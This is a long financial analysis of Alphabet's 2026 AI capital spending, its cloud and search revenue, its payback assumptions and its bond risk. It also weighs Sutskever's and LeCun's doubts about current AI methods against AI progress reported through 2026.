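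However, Alphabet's exposure to such customers is growing. It spent $22.1 billion on private stakes in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow for that half-year was $4.3 billion. Subtracting the spending on private stakes, net of the small amount Alphabet received from selling some, leaves −$16.1 billion. This figure understates the strength of the business, because Alphabet owns the stakes and some of the companies may buy little from Google. But it is a useful lower limit on free cash flow for a lender who wants to be sure that Alphabet is not paying for its own sales.

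These sales appear to be within the rules, but Alphabet discloses less about them than about its depreciation or its gains on shares. Its second-quarter report gives no total for revenue from companies it partly owns, so readers can't tell whether those companies account for 2% or 20% of Google Cloud's sales. The sales could therefore mislead readers more than the six-year depreciation of servers or the SpaceX gains.

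They also deserve the most attention from bondholders, because they raise EBITDA and operating cash flow, the figures lenders rely on. In a downturn, a customer that Alphabet part-owns could cut its purchases just as Alphabet's stake in it lost value. Alphabet would then have less cash coming in and a less valuable stake to sell, but owe the same interest on its bonds.

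## Whether returns have kept up with the spending

When Alphabet announced its much larger capex budget in February 2026, it gave no target for operating income or free cash flow. Investors knew roughly how much Alphabet would spend, but had little idea how much it would earn in return, or when.

AI could also damage the search business that was paying for it. Search brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue, and someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never see a page of ads. Alphabet disclosed the risk that generative AI could reduce search use. If that happens, some of the new revenue from AI would only replace lost search revenue.

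### Cloud growth and profit

The table combines figures from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* and later results. Growth rates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capital expenditure | 95% | 107% | 100% | 114% |
| Growth in Google Cloud revenue | 48% | 63% | 82% | 103% |
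| Growth in Search revenue | 17% | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Google Cloud revenue (billions) | over $17.5 | $20.0 | $24.8 | $30.7 |
| Signed contracts not yet counted as revenue (billions) | $242.8 | over $460 | $514 | $567.7 |

Google Cloud's revenue has grown faster every quarter, and by the third quarter it was growing almost as fast as Alphabet's capex. Alphabet's total revenue grew much more slowly, by 25%, so capex rose from 23.4% to 40.3% of revenue in a year, according to Rijo's calculations.

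Cloud also became more profitable. Its third-quarter operating income rose to $11.1 billion from $3.6 billion a year earlier, and its operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) rose from 24% to 36.2%. Gerut reported that investors had worried that the margin had peaked in the second quarter.

Cloud's margin would be lower if Cloud paid for all the research it benefits from. Alphabet reports most of the cost of its shared AI research separately, under "Alphabet-level activities". These activities cost $5.4 billion in the first quarter, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier, according to Alphabet (2026). Charging half of the $5.4 billion to Cloud would have cut its margin from 33% to just under 20%.

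Excluding European fines in both years, Alphabet's operating income grew by about $6.9 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Google Cloud's grew by $7.5 billion. The rest of the company, including advertising and shared research, therefore earned slightly less overall than a year before, which offset part of Cloud's gain for shareholders.

Part of Cloud's growth also came from selling complete TPU systems, which customers can install in their own data centres. Alphabet doesn't have to build a data centre for these sales, so the revenue is more a return on chip design than on capex. It may also be less regular than rental income. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described growth without these sales as "very, very strong" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*), but that doesn't show how much they contributed.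 Each $1.5 billion of system sales would account for about ten percentage points of Cloud's 103% growth.

### More searches, slower growth in revenue

Search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, to $63.4 billion. Analysts had expected 15% growth, or about $1.7 billion more.

The shortfall came despite growth in searches, which chief executive Sundar Pichai said was the fastest in five years, Xinhua reported. Clicks on ads rose by only 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, according to Rijo. The average price of a click rose by 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from the number of clicks. Together, the increases in clicks and price give growth of about 12%.

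One likely reason is AI Mode, in which Google answers a question at length instead of mainly listing links. These searches earn less than traditional ones, according to Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026), which summarises a Yahoo Finance report. The risk Alphabet disclosed has therefore appeared in a different form, with people using Google more but Google seeming to earn less from each search.

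Alphabet may find better ways to put ads in AI answers, and one weak quarter is not much evidence of a lasting decline. But Search brings in $253 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so each percentage point of lost growth would reduce Alphabet's annual revenue by about $2.5 billion.

### How shareholders reacted

In April, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast to between $180 billion and $190 billion, and its shares rose more than 6% in after-hours trading. Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth* reported that Google Cloud had grown by 63%, while analysts had expected 50%.

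In October, Alphabet left its forecast unchanged and reported less capex for the quarter than analysts had expected. Its Class A shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Shareholders were evidently reacting to revenue as well as the size of the capex budget, since they had accepted a larger budget when revenue beat expectations and became much less patient when it did not.

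Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) attributed the stock's fall to weak ad sales and revenue below expectations. Total revenue was only about $0.3 billion below expectations because other businesses made up for most of the shortfall in Search. The fund manager David Wagner wrote in a note that Gerut quoted that Cloud had done what it was supposed to do, but "the problem is everything else". He mentioned fears that AI was taking business from Google's search. Negative free cash flow added to the worry.

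A loss of about $500 billion in market value makes more sense as a change in what investors expect over decades than as a reaction to a $1.7 billion shortfall. A simple formula values a company at next year's cash for shareholders divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect that cash to grow. If they require 8% and expect growth of 5% a year forever, the company is worth 33 times next year's cash. If they lower expected growth to 4.6%, it is worth 29 times, or 12% less. A small reduction in Search's expected long-term growth was therefore enough to explain the loss, even if shareholders did not believe Search was collapsing.

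### Signed contracts and scarce capacity

Google Cloud's signed contracts are better evidence of future revenue than its growth rate. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines "revenue backlog" as commitments in customer contracts, mainly for Google Cloud, that Alphabet has not yet counted as revenue. The $567.7 billion backlog in September equalled more than four and a half years of Cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate.

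Most of the year's increase in the backlog came in the first quarter, when it grew by more than $217 billion. It then grew by about $54 billion in each of the next two quarters. Because the backlog shrinks as Alphabet fulfills contracts, customers must have signed more in new contracts than this growth shows. If all of Cloud's third-quarter revenue had come from the backlog, new contracts that quarter would have totaled about $84 billion. Some customers pay as they go, without a long contract, so the true figure is between $54 billion and $84 billion.

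Alphabet can collect on its backlog only if its customers can pay. The backlog includes the contract with Crux AI, which Google part-owns, and other large customers are AI companies that depend partly on investors' money. In September, customers' commitments covered only about 61% of Alphabet's own long-term purchase commitments, so advertising and future Cloud customers will have to pay for the rest.

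Alphabet's executives say they could sell more computing capacity if they had it. Pichai made this point in February, and in October Kurian spoke of "extraordinary demand" for TPUs from more than 100 significant customers. Executives have an obvious reason to say this while asking investors for money. But Cloud's revenue doubled while its margin widened, which would be hard if Alphabet were cutting prices to fill empty data centres.

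### What $200 billion of capex must earn

Whether this growth is enough depends on how much revenue the new equipment must bring in. The following example uses simplified assumptions and capex of $200 billion, the midpoint of Alphabet's plan for 2026.

- Servers cost $120 billion and last six years. The 60% share matches Alphabet's split in 2025.
- Buildings and networking equipment cost $80 billion and last 20 years on average.
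- The cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require, is 9%. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.94% on 29 October, according to Fortune, and this adds about four points for risk.
- Half of the revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation.

The margin has to exclude depreciation because the calculation already includes the cost of the equipment. Cloud now earns roughly 50% before depreciation, assuming it bears half of Alphabet's depreciation. That is its 36% operating margin plus depreciation equal to about 14% of its revenue.

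The equipment must then produce enough cash each year to repay its cost and give investors 9% on whatever they have not yet got back. For a cost *P*, a cost of capital *r* and a life of *n* years, the formula is the same as for a mortgage:

yearly cash needed = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

This comes to $26.75 billion a year for the servers and $8.76 billion for the buildings and networks, or about $35.5 billion together. If half of revenue is left after running costs, Alphabet needs $71 billion of extra revenue a year to cover that.

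| Assumptions | Extra revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| As above | $71 billion |
| Servers last four years | $92 billion |
| Servers last three years | $112 billion |
| 40% of revenue is left after running costs | $89 billion |
| 30% of revenue is left after running costs | $118 billion |
| Servers last four years and 40% is left | $115 billion |
| Cost of capital is 7% | $65 billion |
| Cost of capital is 11% | $77 billion |
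| Investors get their money back but no return | $48 billion |

The revenue that Alphabet needs depends far more on how long its servers last than on its cost of capital. Shortening the servers' life from six years to three adds $41 billion, while raising the cost of capital from 9% to 11% adds only $6 billion. So a faster replacement cycle for AI chips would hurt returns much more than the rise in bond yields during 2026.

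In the first case, depreciation would be $24 billion a year, leaving operating income of $11.5 billion, or 16% of the extra revenue. Cloud's operating margin could therefore fall well below 36% even if its new data centres earned their cost of capital, so a falling margin alone would not show that the investment had failed.

Two assumptions in the example favor Alphabet. The first is that servers bring in as much in their sixth year as in their first, although newer chips usually push down the price of older ones. The second is that servers start earning immediately. A one-year delay would raise the $71 billion to about $77 billion. Tax has little effect on the result. If Alphabet can deduct the whole cost of a server at once, tax reduces the cost and the later income in the same proportion. Companies must deduct the cost of buildings over decades, which raises the required revenue a little.

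### Comparing the target with actual growth

Alphabet's revenue rose by $52.8 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it was about $68 billion higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was $25 billion higher, or about $101 billion at a yearly rate. Cloud contributed $62 billion of that $101 billion.

Much of the equipment bought in 2026 was not yet in service, so the growth came mainly from earlier spending and should not all be compared with 2026 capex. On the same assumptions, Alphabet's 2025 capex of $91.4 billion needs to bring in about $32 billion a year. Cloud's growth alone was nearly twice that, though some of it came from TPU systems. So far, revenue has kept up with the spending that produced it, provided that the revenue lasts for the life of the servers.

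If capex reaches the unconfirmed figure of $300 billion in 2027, that year's spending will need another $107 billion of annual revenue, bringing the total for the two years to about $178 billion. If Cloud had to provide all of it, its revenue would have to rise from an annualized $123 billion in the third quarter to about $300 billion. That would take a little over two years at 50% annual growth and almost three and a half at 30%, by which time the first servers would be more than halfway through their six-year life.

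Cloud does not have to earn the whole return on the spending, because Alphabet planned to use nearly half of its machine-learning capacity in 2026 for its own products and research. The return on that share is harder to measure because nobody can observe how much revenue Alphabet would have had without the investment. Some of Search's growth would have happened anyway. But if better AI answers keep a tenth of Search revenue from moving to rivals, they preserve about $25 billion a year that would never appear as growth.

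### Wood's warning and Porat's reply

Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, argued in October 2026 that the most likely long-term result of the AI boom was massive destruction of capital in the United States. Shontell (2026) described the argument in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* and put it to Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer.

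Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wood considers China a technological peer of the United States and thinks its cheaper models could turn large language models into a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price. American companies would then struggle to charge enough to recover their spending. Shontell added that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gets 70% of its usage from outside China.

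Porat answered by pointing to strong demand and scarce capacity. She said the build-out was still early relative to the economic value Alphabet expects from AI, and confirmed that capex would be significantly higher in 2027.

Porat was describing the market in 2026 and Wood was predicting a later one, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. A shortage means that customers want more computing at today's price, but they may not pay that price in 2030. In the payback example, if the price of computing fell by a fifth and running costs stayed the same, revenue would drop from $71 billion to $57 billion, and the cash left after running costs would drop from $35.5 billion to $21 billion. Even if every server stayed busy, that would be less than the $24 billion a year needed just to recover the original cost.

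However, Wood's argument fits companies that mainly sell access to their own models better than it fits Alphabet. Open-weight models also need servers, which Google Cloud can rent out whichever model the customer prefers. Cheaper models might increase demand for computing. Cloud's widening margin is also evidence that competition had not yet forced down its prices.

Alphabet is more exposed through its customers. If open-weight models take business from AI companies that rent computing power from Google, those companies may buy less or fail to honour their contracts. Shontell wrote that new figures suggested growth at Anthropic, one of Google Cloud's large customers, might have flattened. If that continued, some of the demand behind the shortage could disappear quickly, but Alphabet would still have to pay for the chips and buildings it had ordered.

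Wood may therefore be right about American AI companies as a group but wrong about Alphabet. Shontell made a similar distinction, writing that Alphabet could afford its long-term bets, while many companies with less capital were vulnerable. For Alphabet, the most useful evidence would be the price customers pay for computing once supply catches up with demand, which it had not done by December 2026.

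### What shareholders and bondholders need

Shareholders need the investment to earn more than its cost of capital. In the payback example, revenue of $60 billion a year would recover the $200 billion and leave a return of about 5%. Alphabet would make its debt payments and report a profit on the new data centres, but its shareholders would still lose value because they could have expected to earn more by investing elsewhere at similar risk.

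That result would be good enough for lenders who accepted 5%, and Alphabet could pay their interest even if the data centres earned nothing. If it borrowed the whole $200 billion at 5%, its annual interest would rise by $10 billion, from about $5 billion to $15 billion. Its annual operating income was $162 billion at the third-quarter rate, or $138 billion after subtracting the new equipment's depreciation. Interest would take about 11% of the lower figure, though Alphabet would probably lose its AA+ rating.

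A decline in advertising would be much more dangerous to lenders. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion in operating income in the third quarter. That was nearly as much as the whole company earned, because Cloud's profit roughly covered the losses and shared costs elsewhere. Lenders due to be repaid in 2029 can probably ignore a slowdown of a few points in Search growth, but it matters to holders of notes due in 2066 because AI might take away much of Google's advertising long before then.

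Bondholders gain little if the spending succeeds. If Cloud's revenue triples, shareholders will own a much more valuable company, but holders of the 100-year bond will still receive 6.125% a year. Bondholders therefore have reason to prefer a smaller build-out than shareholders do.

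## Sutskever's and LeCun's doubts about current AI methods

The payback calculation depends on Alphabet's servers staying useful for six years. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, who both helped lay the foundations of modern AI, doubt that the methods these servers now run will lead to AI that learns as well as people do. If a different method took over, chips and data centres could lose value long before Alphabet repays its bonds. But neither man was talking about Alphabet's debt, and a change of method would hurt its lenders only if several other conditions were also met.

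### Sutskever and the return to research

Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that led many researchers to use neural networks. He later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In June 2024 he helped found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI more capable than people.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. During the second period, companies could reliably improve a model by adding data and computing power to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They liked this because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of text is limited, so they moved on to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever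 led to good answers. Sutskever thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would improve models but not transform everything, and that the field needed new ideas again.

Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, meaning they apply less of what they have learned to new situations. He compared them to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Models do well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies choose training exercises with the tests in mind, which could help explain why AI's economic impact was so far behind its scores.

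Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought AI that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. According to the AI news site The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He thought even companies that stalled could earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, because their models would be so similar.

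By July 2026 Sutskever himself wanted far more computing power. SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, and Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026). Alphabet is one of SSI's investors (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026), so it would gain a little if his approach succeeded.

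In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) cited an SSI investor as saying that the company's first model was days away. The article suggested that the model could change its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while reading a document. Existing models keep new information only temporarily unless their developers train them again. Much of this was speculation by outside experts, and Sutskever had said nothing about it.

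### LeCun and world models

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2018 for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

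LeCun has been blunter than Sutskever. Two weeks before Alphabet's February bond sale, NYU Courant (2026), his university's mathematics institute, summarised a New York Times interview in which he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end". Brown University (2026) reported that he noted that spring that investors had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS".

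LeCun often supports this view with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). The largest language models train on 20 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At about three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. Since a small child has taken in as much data as the largest models, LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

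This evidence is weaker than it looks. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so 100 terabytes of vision contain much less new information than 100 terabytes of text. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason. And companies no longer train models only on text; Google's Gemini models, for example, also learn from images, audio and video.

LeCun's argument about prediction is stronger. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that a system can act intelligently only if it can predict the consequences of its actions. People can predict that a pen balanced upright on a hand will fall when released, but not the exact direction. A system trained to predict every pixel of the next video frame wastes effort on such details. LeCun said he had tried that approach for about ten years without success.

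AMI's method, a joint embedding predictive architecture, turns what the system sees into a description that leaves out unpredictable details, then predicts how that description will change. A robot with such a "world model" could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks language models cannot do this and that having them write out their reasoning step by step is a very inefficient substitute.

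LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols. He repeated this in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). By contrast, he said, a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. At a conference in July, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for data such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

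Alphabet has invested in this kind of AI too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates virtual worlds that users can move through. However, it produces images frame by frame, which is close to the approach LeCun rejects. Waymo already runs driverless taxis, but only in certain areas.

### Why the difference between them matters

In his interview, Sutskever was not fully persuaded by the driving example. Evolution has given people excellent vision, he said, so a teenager does not start from nothing. He found mathematics and coding more revealing, because people learn them from far fewer examples than models need, even though evolution cannot have prepared people for them.

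Sutskever and LeCun disagree about the areas where AI sells best. If LeCun is right, language models can remain useful for writing software and other work with symbols, while factories and robots need a different kind of AI, which would mostly add a new market for computing. If Sutskever is right, AI that learns better could replace today's models in the work they already do, which would more directly threaten the equipment Alphabet has already bought.

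Both men also run companies that benefit if investors believe the largest developers are on the wrong path. People at those developers, who have interests of their own, disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

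In a later essay, Patel described another reply, that companies can make up for models' slow learning with more training. Models may need a million times as many examples as people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. For instance, an extra $1 billion of training spread over 10 billion sessions would add ten cents to the cost of each.

### What AI has done since

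A year after Sutskever's interview, AI was improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

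The Remote Labor Index bears more directly on Sutskever's complaint about economic impact. It tests AI systems on freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers may have trained their models on similar projects since then, as Sutskever suspected they did with other tests, but that would still have taught the models to do work that customers pay for.

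AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, reports that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Anyone who expected language models to stop improving in 2026 was wrong. LeCun's claim that they would never manage tasks that need planning looks much weaker after the freelance results. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems without having trained on them, and open problems in mathematics seem to qualify. But he had already made an exception for mathematics and coding, and none of these tests involves controlling a robot or a chemical plant.

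Sutskever had expected models to keep improving, so the results don't refute him, but they show that poor generalisation, if it persists, has been less of an obstacle to useful work than his interview suggested. A model that fails almost 60% of freelance projects, or half of the longest tasks it can attempt, is still far from reliable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports part of Sutskever's view. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders usually estimated. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ideas have therefore mattered more than scale, as Sutskever argued, but researchers still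 need large computers to find and test them.

### How much of the spending depends on training

If larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, the effect on Alphabet would depend on how much of its equipment it uses for them. Alphabet planned to use just over half of its machine-learning capacity for cloud customers in 2026, and it does not publish how it splits the rest between Google's own services and model development. The cloud share also includes some training, because customers such as Anthropic can train models on the chips they rent.

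Kaplan's figure gives a rough idea of what one training run costs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs around $210 million, or 0.1% of the $200 billion that Alphabet planned to spend on capex in 2026. Experiments cost much more than final runs. Patel mentioned public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments in 2025, but that is only about 3% of Alphabet's planned capex.

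Most of Alphabet's new capacity is probably for inference, which means running finished models for users, even though Google may train larger models than Anthropic and research budgets have probably grown since 2025. Sutskever said in his interview that the industry's "big loans" were earmarked for inference. His doubts about scaling therefore apply mainly to a small part of what Alphabet is borrowing for. Present demand would not disappear if the next model were disappointing, although customers who rent capacity in the hope of much better models might cut back.

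### Would a new method need fewer machines?

Inventing a method can take very little computing. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and that no single experiment for the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, used more than 64. But companies then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computers to train and run transformers. SSI seems to be following the same path, since it asked for ten times as much computing power once it had results it believed in.

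SSI will use Nvidia's standard AI systems, and Nvidia has invested in AMI as well. Nvidia hopes to sell chips to whoever succeeds, so its investments are poor evidence that either company's ideas will work. They do suggest that Nvidia expects both companies to use hardware much like today's. Google's TPUs have already stayed useful through one change of method. In late 2025, Google was still fully using TPUs from 2017 and 2018, before what Sutskever calls the age of scaling. If a new method needed different chips, Alphabet could still use most of the buildings and power connections, which together with networking equipment make up about 40% of its capex.

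A method that runs on the same chips could still need far fewer of them. Globes raised this possibility for SSI's model, and Gamble argued, without giving measurements, that AMI's approach should need less computing than predicting every pixel. If a task needed a tenth of the computing, customers would have to use ten times as much AI to keep demand for computing from falling. So far, use has grown fast enough to sustain demand. The algorithmic gains that Kaplan described came while Google could not supply all the computing its customers wanted, and a summer 2026 episode of the investing podcast Invest Like the Best discussed rising prices for old AI chips. Demand could fall if algorithms improved faster than customers found new uses.

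Continual learning might increase the need for hardware. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte of memory, and a thousand users can share that copy. If all the weights changed separately for each user, a thousand users would need a thousand copies. Developers would probably store only small changes for each person, but even those would take memory on top of the shared copy.

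### Timing and the bonds

Even if AI methods never change, servers bought in 2026 will reach the end of their assumed life in 2032, and $14.5 billion of the $20 billion of dollar notes Alphabet issued in February mature after that. The risk from a new method depends on whether it arrives before the servers have earned back their cost.

Sutskever forecasts a human-like learner in 5 to 20 years, which means between late 2030 and 2045. A server bought in mid-2026 would have used up three quarters of its life by late 2030. LeCun's alternative also looks years away. In *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, FutureSearch expects AMI's first public release around May 2028 and gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

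Later purchases carry more of the risk. If Alphabet bought $120 billion of servers at the start of every year from 2026 to 2030 and depreciated them evenly over six years, $300 billion of their cost would remain at the end of 2030. A new method that made the servers obsolete then would be very expensive for shareholders. Alphabet could buy less if it saw warning signs earlier, but its long-term supply contracts limit how quickly it could cut back.

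It is also unclear who will profit from progress in AI. Anthropic, not Google, built the model that scored 41.3% on freelance work. Alphabet benefits when Anthropic rents its chips, but it needs customers like Anthropic to be able to pay. If these companies earn high revenue but little profit, as Sutskever expects, that would be a problem for Alphabet even if models kept improving.

The main danger for lenders is still that Alphabet loses search advertising, and a new AI method could speed up that loss. Holders of the notes due in 2066 would be exposed to it, because even the end of Sutskever's 20-year range comes two decades before Alphabet has to repay them.
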